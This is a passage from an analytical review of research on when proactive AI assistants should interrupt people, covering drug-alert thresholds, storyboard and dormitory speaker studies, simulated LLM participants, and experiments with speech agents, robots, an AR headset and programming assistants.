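With a harm this serious, a good rule may have a low acceptance rate. If a needed warning does 500 times as much good as a needless one does harm, Horvitz's threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2 percent. The software should then interrupt even when more than 99 percent of its warnings are unnecessary. This reasoning works for a few grave dangers, but if designers apply it to hundreds of interactions, doctors may stop reading the warnings. Each needless alert then does more harm than wasting the moment it takes to dismiss.

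Experts can also identify what should not interrupt. The Brussels hospital's database included 24 of the 33 low-priority interactions, but the hospital had switched off alerts for all 24, which could otherwise have triggered 53,437 alerts during the study. Cornu and colleagues still recommend keeping the information available on request, since withholding it entirely may also carry a risk.

Experts may also know of duties that the user would rather ignore. In a hospital, interruptions burden the doctor, but the patient is the one at risk if the assistant stays silent, so the doctor's preference alone cannot determine when it should interrupt. Regulators may make some of these decisions. South Korea, for example, developed its drug-interaction rules nationally from official drug labels, and a government agency enforced them.

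An expert panel can therefore have good grounds for requiring a warning to the doctor before a patient takes both tranylcypromine and procarbazine. But the panel cannot tell from pharmacology whether the doctor will pay more attention to the warning when choosing the drug or when signing the order. A hospital has to try both timings with doctors at work to find out.

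## Asking the intended users

An assistant's intended users know things that a panel of specialists does not, such as which parts of their day are too busy for questions. Researchers can consult them in a workshop before the assistant exists, show them drawings of it in use, or ask them at home just after a device has spoken to them. These methods differ mainly in how much users have to imagine.

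### Workshops with future users

Supporters of participatory design argue that people should have a say in technology that affects them, and that they know their own work better than designers do. *Pragmatic Tools or Empowering Friends?* (2025), on the co-design of AI writing companions, credits the approach with giving participants a sense of ownership over the product. *Eliciting User Requirements for AI-Enhanced Learning Environments using a Participatory Approach* (2025) stresses the expertise and experience participants contribute.

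Neither argument depends on participants predicting their own behaviour. When call-centre staff say that an assistant must never speak while a customer is on the line, they are making a decision about their working conditions, which cannot turn out to be false. But they may be wrong if they say they would welcome advice straight after each call, because that is a prediction. A list of design requirements can contain both decisions and predictions, but only the predictions need testing.

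*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) describes sessions in which participants came up with ideas for a virtual co-host, an AI agent meant to make meetings more inclusive. The researchers concluded that the co-host should ask selected people in the meeting for feedback before deciding what to do, and then intervene gently and in private. They built a prototype based on these conclusions.

Both conclusions depend on predictions that people would answer the co-host honestly and that a private hint would change how someone behaved in the meeting. The researchers treated these as assumptions to test in a laboratory study, and planned to check at each stage whether users accepted the co-host's behaviour and whether it worked. They were right to check both, because people may accept a very gentle hint without acting on it.

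Participants have less to imagine if they have just done the task. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), people brainstormed about a chatbot companion in 105-minute workshops, then said what features a tool for such sessions should have. However, the researchers asked what an AI should do at points they had already identified, so the workshops dealt more with how the AI should intervene than with when. In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026), participants first tried ChatWise, a tool that supports people while they use chatbots such as ChatGPT. They then identified the points where they wanted support and sorted their needs into what the designers must, should or could build. They could object to something they had experienced, though only during a single short task.

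Workshops like these are good for identifying plausible moments to interrupt and limits that an assistant should respect regardless of what users tolerate.

### Nine storyboards

Storyboards let researchers ask every participant about the same interruption. *Expanding Speech Interaction for Domestic Activities* (Zargham, 2024) reprints a 2022 study in which 15 people aged 22 to 35 judged nine short cartoons. In each one, a smart speaker called Jay spoke unprompted. The characters had no facial expressions, so that the drawings would not suggest how to react. Participants ranked the scenes by usefulness, appropriateness and invasiveness. The table gives the median ranks, where 1 means the most useful, appropriate or invasive.

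| What Jay does | Useful | Appropriate | Invasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a fire, calls for help and wakes the residents | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Suspects an infection from a cough and offers to arrange a doctor's appointment | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Reminds someone who keeps snoozing the alarm about a meeting | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Offers recipes to friends who are wondering what to eat | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Offers help with new headphones when a friend is too busy | 4 | 4 | 7 |
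| Suggests watching less television than last night | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Corrects friends who are discussing history | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Settles a disagreement by quoting what the two people said earlier | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Gives away a quiz answer | 9 | 9 | 3 |

Participants often found an intervention helpful but disproportionately intrusive, which the researchers named the proactivity dilemma. One participant called the disagreement scene "very useful but very scary". Another said they had always dreamed of having such a system.

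The dilemma affects Horvitz's threshold because even help that someone wants can feel intrusive. In the earlier example with a benefit of 4 and a harm of 1, the threshold was 0.20. If intrusion adds a harm of 2 to every intervention, the benefit falls to 2 and the harm rises to 3, so the threshold becomes 3/5, or 0.60. A designer who counts intrusion only when the assistant guesses wrong will set the threshold too low.

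The rankings do not show which scenes people would accept. Someone who would accept all nine scenes and someone who would accept only the fire alarm could rank the scenes in the same order. Two participants said that emergencies were the only acceptable reason for Jay to speak first.

Rankings can also hide a difference between usefulness and appropriateness. In this study the two rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.91. But in the researchers' earlier survey, which used mostly the same scenes, people rated the interventions much lower for appropriateness than for usefulness. Both results can hold, because lowering every scene's rating by two points would leave the order unchanged. A team that wants to know when an assistant should speak therefore needs ratings or yes-or-no answers as well as rankings.

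Twelve of the 15 interviewees wanted Jay to speak in front of other people only if the matter was urgent. Eight rejected proactive features they had not approved beforehand, particularly advice about healthier habits. For non-urgent matters, the researchers proposed that the speaker first give a cue, then name the topic, and wait for permission after each step.

### What a storyboard leaves out

Participants generally assumed that Jay had understood the situation, although some worried about false alarms. Those who ranked this scene highly for usefulness were judging a single offer, whereas a real assistant would make many and often guess wrong. Suppose that 2 percent of coughing spells come from an infection that needs a doctor, and that the software flags 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 spells, it would flag 18 correctly and 98 wrongly, so about 84 percent of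 its offers to arrange an appointment would be mistaken.

A storyboard also leaves out repetition, and a reminder that seems considerate in a cartoon may be irritating on the tenth morning. Someone looking at a cartoon also has no task of their own for Jay to interrupt. In the cough scene, Jay addressed an elderly person, but the oldest participant was 35.

Zargham acknowledges that participants may feel differently in the real situation. But researchers can't easily stage a house fire or a private quarrel, and a storyboard lets them ask about both.

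In *Exploring use cases and user perception of a proactive voice assistant*, participants experienced an in-car assistant's suggestions in a driving simulator before judging them, so they had less to imagine. They were most receptive to help with office work during the ride and to offers that contributed to their well-being. The simulated car was automated, so the results may not apply to someone who is busy driving.

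### Is now a good time to talk?

In *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2020) came closer to a real interruption. For a week, they kept a speaker in each of 20 dormitory rooms shared by two students. During agreed hours, the speaker asked, "Is now a good time to talk?" about every 20 minutes, at random or when a camera detected movement. The students answered yes or no and said what they were doing. Cha and colleagues had told them to imagine services such as restocking groceries or booking cinema tickets.

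The students said yes in 1,859 of 3,500 usable answers, or 53 percent. The rate varied with what they were doing, from 98 percent when they had just come in from outside to 4 percent when they were asleep. It was 92 percent when they were online or using their phones, 85 percent during chores, 36 percent during video games, and 21 percent during work or study. In interviews, students said their answers depended on how absorbed, rushed or tired they were, their mood, and whether they could hear and speak. Some also refused because talking would disturb their roommate.

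Students said yes 82 percent of the time when they were moving from one activity to another, compared with 51 percent when the speaker asked at random. This suggests that a speaker should interrupt during transitions, but it would have trouble detecting them. When the camera triggered the question, the overall rate was only 60 percent, because the camera also reacted to people leaving the room (35 percent) and to small movements such as stretching. Cha and colleagues could identify the transitions because the students had described what they were doing.

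The question itself interrupted people. It startled one person in a pilot test, so the researchers added a soft chime and a gentler voice, but it still woke people up in the main study. By the time a student says no, the speaker has already disturbed them. A yes is also ambiguous, because someone who has lost their concentration may feel that the speaker might as well continue. Asking more often gives researchers a fuller record of the day, but it also changes what happens that day.

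Students who said yes did not then receive a service. They had to describe their activity whichever answer they gave, so agreeing took no extra effort. A student who has just come home may be free to talk but have no interest in ordering toilet paper. The 98 percent therefore measures interruptibility, as the office workers' ratings do, and not the probability of need in Horvitz's formula.

A user's single yes to an interruption also combines several decisions. In *Investigating User-perceived Impacts of Contextual Factors on Opportune Moments*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked 74 phone users separate questions about good moments to receive an alert, glance at it, engage with it and act on it. The length of the interaction matters too. Koh, Lee and colleagues, who study language lessons of three to ten minutes on smart speakers, point out that researchers know little about good moments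 for proactive interactions lasting more than a minute.

### Imagined and experienced interruptions

The storyboard and dormitory studies appear to differ on how much the presence of other people matters. Most of the storyboard participants wanted Jay to keep quiet in company unless the matter was urgent. The students said yes only slightly less often when their roommate was there (50 percent of the time) than when they were alone (55 percent). But the roommates were usually doing separate things, whereas several of the storyboards showed Jay interrupting a conversation. When the roommates were doing something together, the students said yes 44 percent of the time. Much of the apparent gap between the studies may therefore come from the situations they covered, rather than from whether participants imagined or experienced them.

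The two groups differed more over privacy. Zargham's participants worried about it more than anything else, even though the researchers had asked them to assume that the speaker processed all data locally. Most of the students lived with a camera and a recording device for a week without expressing concern. But they had volunteered, and some said they trusted the researchers and the university's ethics rules. They might not have trusted a company as readily.

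These comparisons involve different people, so they can't show how well anyone predicts their own reactions. Attitudes and behaviour can differ in either direction. For example, survey respondents called the drug alerts useful but doctors mostly overrode them, while the workers answered more calls when their status showed them as busy.

Some evidence suggests that the students' answers about transitions carry over to behaviour. *Exploring Context-Aware Mental Health Self-Tracking* (Lim, Koh and colleagues, 2024) reports a four-week home study in which 20 people answered a speaker's questions about their mental health. Asking at transitions could increase how often they responded. This is better evidence of acceptance than a yes with no consequences, because the participants did what the speaker asked, but it does not establish that the interruption left them better off.

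A more direct test would have each student predict, before researchers install the speaker, how often they would say yes while studying, resting or doing chores. Researchers could then compare the predictions with that student's answers over the week, and have the speaker deliver a real service after some of the yeses. If students ranked the activities well but overestimated how often they would say yes, designers could use storyboards to choose which moments to try, but would need a field study to set the threshold.

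### Simulated users

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models as simulated participants. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* introduces GIDEA, a platform on which GPT-4o plays both the assistant and participants with assigned backgrounds and personalities. The ten studies repeated on GIDEA include those by Zargham and by Cha and colleagues.

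The simulated findings had an average similarity of 0.88 to the original ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers had GPT-4o summarise the human and simulated answers to each research question, used another model to convert the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how closely the lists matched. But two summaries can cover the same subject in similar words and still disagree about when to interrupt. A baseline, such as the similarity between findings from two unrelated studies of smart speakers, would make the score easier to interpret.

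The detailed results from the rerun of the dormitory study are less encouraging. The simulated students said yes extremely often while asleep, and much less often than the real students when they were resting, doing chores or had just come home. A speaker that followed these answers would wake people up but stay silent when they came home. Yet the simulated students gave reasons much like those of the real students, such as not wanting to lose concentration while studying, so plausible reasons are poor evidence that a simulated person would respond as a real one does.

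The storyboard rankings matched better. The correlation between the simulated and human median ranks works out at about 0.85 for usefulness and 0.67 for invasiveness. The two groups agreed on the easy cases, with both considering the fire alarm the most useful intervention and the quiz spoiler the least. The largest error was on the scene where a designer would most need advice, a disagreement between two people. The human participants ranked it as the most invasive scene, while the simulated ones ranked it sixth.

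The researchers note that simulated people tend to accept interruptions too readily, partly because the simulation does not model tiredness, hesitation or background noise. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the original papers in training, which would make their findings easier to reproduce than those of a new study.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* describes an assistant trained on simulated users. GPT-4.1 generated a week of activities for each of 1,000 fictional people and simulated their reactions to proposed interruptions, which produced about 100,000 training examples. After training, 82 percent of the assistant's decisions to speak or stay silent matched what a simulated user would accept, up from 14 percent before.

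The improvement is less impressive than it looks. If the untrained model always gave a valid decision, doing the opposite each time would have been right 86 percent of the time. The score also depended on which model simulated the user. After further adaptation to individual users, the assistant matched GPT-4.1's judgements 87.5 percent of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4's only 54.6 percent and Llama 3.1's only 40.4 percent. A coin toss would match any of them about half the time. The assistant had apparently learned to match the judgements of the model that generated its training data, and there is no reason to assume that real users would judge the same way.

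Newer models may imitate people more accurately, but even a perfect simulation of the storyboard study would only reproduce what 15 people thought about a set of cartoons, including any mistakes they made about their own reactions. To validate an interruption with simulated users, researchers would have to show that simulated responses predict what people do when a working assistant interrupts them. Until then, simulated users are more useful for preparation, such as finding confusing questions or choosing scenes to show real participants.

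The researchers in the 1,000-persona study say that simulation cannot replace real users, and they also tested their assistant with 34 people. Participants compared pairs of replies to everyday situations and preferred the personalised reply 62 percent of the time. The researchers treat this result as descriptive because they calculated that a sample this size could reliably detect only a preference of about 74 percent or more. In a second part, a version that adapted to users' feedback received higher average ratings for trust and comfort than one that did not, but each version had only about 11 users. Both parts used storyboards, so participants were still imagining the interruptions.

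## Experiments that build an elicited rule and test it

Once researchers have elicited an interruption rule, they can build an assistant that follows it and compare it with one that doesn't. Khan and colleagues based SpotMe on a Wizard of Oz study but did not compare it with an alternative. Other researchers have made such comparisons using a talking computer agent, a mobile robot, an augmented-reality headset and two programming assistants. Their results depend heavily on what the alternative was, who did the rating and what the researchers measured.

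### How people interrupt a Tetris player

In *Eliciting Spoken Interruptions to Inform Proactive Speech Agent Design*, Edwards, Janssen and colleagues (2021) first recorded how people interrupt someone who is busy, to learn how a speech assistant should do it. In their study, 52 online workers each watched someone play Tetris, a video game in which the player steers falling blocks into place. At a random moment, each worker received a prompt to find out something about the player, such as whether they had any pets, and asked aloud in their own words.

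The workers watched recordings, but they believed that the player was live and would rate how well timed and how distracting each question was. They also believed that the best total score would win a bonus. Nobody rated the questions. The researchers labelled half of the 16 questions urgent and told the workers that the player's ratings of these would count ten times as much.

People began speaking after an average of 3.2 seconds when the question was urgent and 3.4 seconds when it was not, a small but statistically significant difference. Urgency did not detectably change how long they spoke, and it made no clear difference to whether they used an opening such as "hi" or "excuse me". They used one in 108 of the 709 usable trials, and half of the people never did.

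The participants' explanations varied more than their timing. For urgent questions, 30 of the 52 said they had spoken as soon as they could. For the other questions, only nine said this, while 33 said they had looked for a suitable moment in the game, such as when a block had just landed or the next move was easy.

People hurried the urgent questions, which is odd because the label meant that a badly timed question would have worse consequences for them. That was a reason to choose the moment more carefully. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have taken "urgent" to mean that the question could not wait. If so, the recordings show how people respond to the word, which may differ from how they respond when a badly timed interruption has worse consequences.

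No player rated the questions, so we also can't tell from the recordings which interruptions were good and which were bad. One person admitted to starting at a good moment but finishing during a risky one. The study identifies plausible moments and ways to interrupt, and shows that people differ widely in both.

### Giving human habits to a machine

Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2024) then turned such habits into rules for a computer voice in *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents*. They took most of the details from a later experiment in Edwards's 2023 doctoral thesis, in which viewers of easy and hard Tetris games picked out suitable moments to interrupt, typically when the player was doing little.

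The adaptive agent always began speaking at one of these moments, about three seconds after receiving an urgent question and five seconds after receiving any other. It spoke 10 percent faster when the question was urgent and opened with a phrase such as "hey" or "excuse me" when the game was easy. It also used wording from people in the earlier experiment, asking "Got any pets?" where the prompt read "Do you have any cats or dogs?".

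The fixed agent read each question as written, at a constant speed, after about four seconds. The researchers made sure that it never began at a moment people had picked as suitable. An agent that ignored the game would have begun at some of these moments by chance, so the comparison favoured the adaptive agent.

Eighty people watched 12 short videos of each agent interrupting a player they could not see. They rated every interruption and then filled in a questionnaire about the agent as a conversation partner, with 18 pairs of words such as "dependable" and "unreliable". The table gives the average scores.

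| Measure | Fixed agent | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| The question came at a good moment (1 to 5) | 2.33 | 2.22 |
| The assistant asked in an appropriate way (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.21 |
| Quality as a conversation partner (18 to 126) | 72.6 | 67.0 |

Edwards and colleagues preregistered three predictions: that the adaptive agent would score higher on timing, on manner and on quality as a partner. All three predictions failed. The agents did not differ significantly on timing, and the adaptive agent scored significantly lower on manner and on quality as a partner. Viewers mainly considered it less competent and dependable. They found the two agents about equally human-like.

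The result for manner is uncertain because the paper gives two wordings for that item. In its description of the procedure, viewers rated whether the question "was asked in a disruptive way". If they saw that wording, a lower score is better and the adaptive agent did better on manner. However, the fixed agent also did better on the questionnaire about the agent as a partner, which does not depend on this item.

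The timing ratings matter most for an interruption rule. One group of viewers had picked the suitable moments, and a second group, watching the same game, rated interruptions at those moments no higher than interruptions deliberately timed to avoid them. The elicited judgements therefore failed to predict even other onlookers' ratings.

### Why the adaptive agent may have failed

Edwards and colleagues changed the timing, wording, speed and opening phrase together, so they cannot tell which of these viewers disliked. A viewer who found "Got any pets?" too abrupt may have marked down the timing as well. Comparing two agents that differed only in when they spoke would have given a clearer answer about timing. They chose the broad comparison because nobody had yet tested whether adapting made any difference.

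The adaptive agent also copied some human habits inexactly. In the thesis experiment, people were more likely to use an opening phrase when the game was easy, but the agent used one in every easy game. In the 2021 study, where all the games were easy, people used one in only 15 percent of trials. The agent's wording also came from several people, some terse and some chatty. An agent that combines the habits of many people may resemble none of them, which could be why viewers found it undependable. The researchers suggest that viewers did not have enough time with the agent to learn what it was adapting to.

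The viewers were also not the people interrupted. A red dot, which the player would not have seen, showed them when the agent had received its question. They knew the agent was supposed to ask quickly, so some may have judged the delay instead of the state of the game. Most viewers rarely played Tetris, and onlookers are poor judges of interruptibility even in familiar settings such as offices. Edwards and colleagues reply that ratings from players would probably not have changed the findings, because the results went in the opposite direction to the predictions. This is a fair defence of the result for quality as a partner, but it is weaker for timing, where the difference was small and the player would have felt the effect most.

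Researchers still use ratings from viewers. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes an assistant that watches people carry out practical tasks and gives them step-by-step instructions. Twenty people tried it, but they compared it with three other systems by rating videos of the help each system had generated.

People may also hold machines to different norms. When a person says "excuse me", they acknowledge that they are taking up someone's attention. The same words from software may seem like a pretence, and Edwards and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disliked speech agents that acted like humans. Their experiment can't test this explanation because it had no human interrupter. A further study could play viewers the same recordings and tell half of them that the speaker is a person. If that half rated the speaker higher, designers would have reason to distrust any rule copied from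 human behaviour, including a wizard's.

A simpler explanation is that neither agent had anything useful to say, since the player gained nothing from being asked about pets. In Horvitz's formula, when the benefit is zero the threshold is C / (C + 0), or 1, so no moment is good enough to interrupt. The average timing ratings for both agents were below the midpoint of the scale, which fits. A timing rule might do better if the messages were useful.

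### A robot that asks for help

In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) collected ratings from the people who were interrupted. Their 42 participants built structures from wooden pieces in a mock factory, following instructions on a tablet, while a mobile robot kept coming in to ask for help with its own building tasks. The researchers also staged two breaks of about six minutes, which they blamed on technical faults, so that the robot would sometimes find the participant on the couch or looking at a phone. Participants could ignore the robot, which left after two minutes.

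Each participant met one of three versions of the robot. The first waited for a random time before approaching. The second approached when a wizard, watching through the robot's camera, signalled a good moment. The third used a statistical model to time its approach. Two of the researchers had labelled the model's training recordings moment by moment, following the same instructions as the wizards. The tablet recorded whether the participant had a building task at the time, so the researchers could check the timing against that record instead of relying on opinion.

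| | Random | Model | Wizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions during a building task (average) | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Requests ignored per participant (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait for help when the robot arrived during a task (median) | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Rating for good timing and consideration (median, 2 to 10) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Participants clearly preferred the wizard's timing to the model's, and the model's to random timing. But timing made no detectable difference to how many tasks were completed, counting both the participants' and the robot's. A small difference would be hard to detect with 14 people in each group. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that participants ignored the robot when they were busy, which protected their own work at the expense of the robot's. Good timing therefore made the interruptions more acceptable and saved the robot time. Nobody worked without a robot,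 so the experiment cannot compare being interrupted with being left alone.

How much time the robot saves also depends on what counts as lost time. When the participant was busy, the wizard held the robot back for 176 seconds on average, compared with 17 seconds for the random version. The researchers did not count this wait as wasted, because a robot could use it to look for another helper. In a workshop with only one worker, the wait would be wasted and would count against the wizard's version.

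The model did much worse than the people whose judgements it learned from. The two researchers' labels agreed almost perfectly with the tablet's record, but the model closed only about a quarter of the gap between random timing and the wizard's. Interruptions during tasks were at 41 percent with random timing, 32 percent with the model and 4 percent with the wizard. A system trained on people's judgements therefore has to be tested itself, even if those people can recognise the right moment.

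The two wizards also behaved differently, although Banerjee and colleagues had given them the same instructions. Both were told to treat each moment as a still picture, to ignore the tablet's screen and what they had learned of the schedule, and to give the human's and the robot's tasks equal weight. The first wizard never interrupted a building task. The second liked to approach just as the participant was finishing and sometimes came too early, so about 9 percent of this wizard's interruptions fell during a task. Participants ignored the first wizard less often and responded faster, in about 10 seconds compared with 21 for the second, but they rated both about equally for timing and consideration.

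The researchers had each wizard run half of the sessions to balance out such differences. If they had hired only one wizard, the standard for judging the model would have depended on whom they chose. These wizards had an easy job, because they mostly had to see whether someone was building or resting. Wizards who must judge whether a writer is stuck or thinking have more room to disagree.

### Matching a designer's timing

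Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) consulted twelve experts while developing *Satori*, an assistant for an augmented-reality headset, which overlays text and pictures on what the wearer sees. Six were professional designers, who each planned guidance for two of four household tasks, including making coffee and cleaning a room. For each step, they decided whether the user needed help, when it should appear and for how long, and what form it should take. Some designers tied help to the user, such as an instruction shown when the user got stuck, while others tied it to an object, such as a reminder shown when a mop pad was dirty.

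The researchers merged these plans, settled inconsistencies through discussion, and built a version in which a hidden experimenter triggered the guidance from a keyboard. The other six experts, researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction, helped design the automatic version. The psychologists recommended that it model what users believe, what they want to achieve and what they intend to do next. Satori estimates these from the headset's camera using several AI models, including GPT-4V.

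Sixteen people used and rated both versions. Satori averaged 5.97 out of 7 for whether guidance appeared at the right moment, and the designers' version averaged 5.53. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people that does not show the two were equally good. Li and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out the new system being worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. For timing, the data ruled out Satori being worse by more than half a point. The workload ratings were less conclusive. The test succeeded for frustration and for how well people felt they had performed, but not for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure or effort.

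Matching a wizard's choices validates an interruption rule only if the wizard was right. Suppose a wizard interrupts 100 times and users welcome 60 of the interruptions. A system that copies all 100 matches the wizard perfectly but makes 40 interruptions that users don't welcome. A second system that drops 30 of those 40 reproduces only 70 percent of the wizard's choices, but users welcome 60 of its 70 interruptions, or 86 percent. Scoring by agreement with the wizard would still rank the second system below the first.

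Three of the system's researchers compared recordings of Satori with the designers' version and judged that Satori gave the proper help at the proper time in about 82 percent of cases. Users rated Satori significantly higher than the designers' version for reflecting what they intended to do, so the designers' version was not the best possible standard, and some of the remaining 18 percent may have been improvements.

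The users' ratings are better evidence and support a claim of acceptance, because users considered the designers' timing fairly good and Satori's at least about as good. But a non-inferiority drug trial normally compares a new drug with one already shown to work, and nobody had shown that the designers' guidance was better than, say, a printed list of instructions. The test would still have succeeded if both versions were slightly worse than the list.

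Satori's users also helped control its timing. When it detected a new task or the end of a step, it asked them for confirmation before showing anything further. Li and colleagues added this because prediction errors built up from one step to the next. The ratings therefore apply to predictions that users could correct, and they might have been lower if Satori had acted on its predictions alone. When it was wrong, some users carried on with the task instead of pressing "No", and checked now and then whether it had caught up.

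The tasks were also a fairly easy test of timing, because someone following unfamiliar instructions expects another one at the end of each step. A person who already knows the task may not want to wait for it. An experienced participant in *Pro²Assist* said that having to wait for the instruction on a short, simple step was not useful.

### More tests passed, fewer people pleased

Researchers can measure benefit more clearly in programming, because they can count how many automatic tests the finished code passes. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The ordinary assistant answered questions, and the proactive ones could also offer suggestions, such as a bug fix, as one-line summaries that the student could expand.

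The researchers based their timing rule on earlier research on how programmers work and a pilot study with four people. The assistant made no suggestions while the student was typing, offered them after five seconds of inactivity, and left at least 20 seconds between offers. It responded immediately when the student's code produced an error. One version could show how a suggestion would change the code. Another cut the minimum gap between offers to five seconds, showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, and removed some of the model's instructions.

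| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the changes | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant. The second and third versions helped about equally. The first seems to have helped more than the third, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Far fewer students preferred the third version than the second, and they called the third "distracting" and "annoying". A team that defined success as passing more tests would therefore call all three timing rules validated, but would reject the third if it went by students' preferences instead.

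The ordinary assistant was an imperfect control because, unlike the proactive versions, it could not see the student's code. One student preferred the proactive assistant because it "had more context". Part of the improvement may therefore come from the assistant knowing what the student is working on, whether or not it speaks first. To isolate the value of interrupting, Chen and colleagues would have needed an assistant that could see the code but waited for a question.

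### When the pause means thinking

In *Need Help?*, students passed more tests with the proactive assistants. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit. Eighteen computer science students each completed three programming tasks, using a different version of a GPT-4 assistant for each. One version mostly waited for requests. A second, CodeGhost, sent messages and edited the code unprompted. The third, Codellaborator, did the same but also showed a moving cursor and a note about what it was doing, and allowed conversations attached to particular lines of code.

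Pu and colleagues based their timing rules on research on interruptions and on existing programming tools. They applied the advice to interrupt when mental workload is low by having the assistant offer help after 30 seconds of inactivity. To follow the advice to interrupt between subtasks, they had it offer help when a student finished a block of code, ran the program or pasted in several lines. The assistant also responded when a student wrote a comment in the code or kept some of it selected.

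The two proactive versions intervened 398 times. Students engaged with 212 of the interventions (53 percent), ignored or did not notice 138 (35 percent), and found 48 (12 percent) disruptive. They took up help most often after pasting in code (73 percent), writing a comment (69 percent) or running the program (67 percent). Finishing a block of code was a much worse trigger. Students ignored about half of the messages sent at that point, many of which only acknowledged the finished code and asked whether the student needed anything else.

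The inactivity rule did not work as intended. Students said that when they stopped typing for a long time, they were usually planning or solving a problem, so their mental workload was high. They preferred to ask for help after failing to solve the problem themselves. The research behind the rule may be sound, but it was a mistake to treat inactivity as a sign of low workload. The mistake is easy to make. Zhao and colleagues also chose long pauses as a signal for their agent, and the Lumière experts treated a sudden pause as a clue.

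Yet *Need Help?* used a much shorter pause, and most students liked two of its three versions. Delivery may explain the difference, because a collapsed one-line summary is easier to ignore than an assistant that starts a conversation or changes the code. The same pause could therefore justify showing a summary but not the more intrusive interruptions. Chen and colleagues did not report separately how students responded to suggestions after a pause, so this comparison is only tentative.

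Students spent about 19 seconds interpreting each response from the proactive versions, down from 35 with the version that waited. Pu and colleagues describe this as an increase in efficiency, but task completion time averaged about 17 minutes and did not differ significantly between versions. The average per response can also fall because the assistant adds needless messages that are quick to read. A student who reads one answer for 35 seconds and then a needless message for 10 averages 22.5 seconds per response, but spends 45 seconds in total.

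Students also felt more disrupted by the two proactive versions. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at 4.6 for CodeGhost and 3.8 for Codellaborator, compared with 1.6 for the version that waited. Codellaborator's visible cursor and attached conversations may have helped, as some students said in interviews, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant.

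### Choosing the outcome

A performance measure and a rating can both be accurate and still support different conclusions, so researchers have to decide which one to judge the rule by before they see the results. Edwards and colleagues did this by registering their predictions. Without that commitment, a team with several measures can pick whichever one favours its rule. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers who study assistants for groups often measure task outcomes and neglect timing. Those researchers may therefore not learn whether participants wanted the interruptions.

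Whether people like a proactive assistant matters even to an employer who cares only about output, because people can switch off an assistant that annoys them. Suppose the students in *Need Help?* who preferred ordinary chat switched the proactive assistant off, and the others kept the average improvement. Across all students, the first version's gain would fall from 18 to about 16 percent (0.90 × 18), and the gain from the third version, which made frequent suggestions, would fall from 11.6 to about 5.5 percent (0.47 × 11.6). The first version's gain would then be about three times as large as the third's, compared with about one and a half times as large in the study's measurements.

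Users can also rate an assistant highly and still have problems later. Several of the students who tried Codellaborator worried about losing control of their code or failing to understand it. One said that the assistant seemed "ahead of you in terms of its understanding". Others did not mind, and one pointed out that many people write and modify code in industry anyway. Counting the tests passed or collecting ratings at the end of the session would not settle who is right. Researchers could ask the students to change their programs a week later without the assistant, then compare how well they do with the code they wrote under each version.

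## Assistants in everyday use

In most experiments so far, people tried an assistant for an hour or two on a task researchers had set. People doing their own work have deadlines, get the same kind of interruption many times, and can switch the assistant off.

### The Office Assistant

Microsoft released the Office Assistant with Office 97. It is best remembered for Clippy, an animated paperclip that many users found irritating. The Assistant descended from the Lumière project, so its unpopularity can look like a failure of the Wizard of Oz studies behind that project.

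*Lumiere Project* describes a prototype from Horvitz's group that estimated the probability that the user would welcome help, and opened a small window only when that probability passed a threshold. The user could adjust the threshold with a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The window did not take over the keyboard, and if the user ignored it, it closed with a brief apology.

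The version that Microsoft sold used models from Horvitz's group to interpret users' requests, but only after users had turned to the Assistant themselves. The Office team added fairly simple rules for when the character should offer a tip. Horvitz says his group worried that these tips would distract people. The group hoped that later versions would use its own timing method, with windows that users didn't have to dismiss.

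On this account, the public never tried a rule derived from the wizard studies, so its dislike of the Assistant is weak evidence against those studies. Users would probably have resented crude tips whether or not the studies' experts had good judgement. But the history doesn't support the studies either, because nobody knows how well the Lumière rule would have worked over months of office work. Horvitz is also comparing his own design with one that replaced it, and the two differed in more than timing.

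Microsoft put more than 25,000 hours of usability studies into Office 97, and some of its studies tested how people reacted to different versions of the Assistant. A lack of laboratory testing therefore does not explain the Assistant's poor reception. But laboratory sessions, like storyboards, largely leave out the repetition of everyday use.

### Developers at work

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several moments for interrupting programmers at work. Its assistant, ProAIDE, suggests ways to improve code quality inside a commercial code editor made by the software company JetBrains. First, seven JetBrains developers each tried a prototype on their own project for about an hour while thinking aloud.

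These developers recommended offering help after a commit, when a programmer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. One explained, "I separate writing code and optimizing it." They also found it intrusive when the chat panel opened by itself, so the researchers used a small notice that a developer could open or close. Kuo and colleagues describe the commit timing both as part of the first prototype and as a request from the developers, so the developers either proposed it or endorsed it.

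Fifteen professional developers then used ProAIDE for five days of ordinary work. The researchers logged 5,732 interaction points, including 229 unprompted offers of help. Developers opened 52 percent of the 155 offers that followed a commit. They opened 46 percent of the 35 offers that followed an ambiguous instruction to the AI, dismissed 23 percent and ignored the rest. They opened 31 percent of the 39 offers that came right after they declined an edit proposed by the AI, and dismissed 62 percent.

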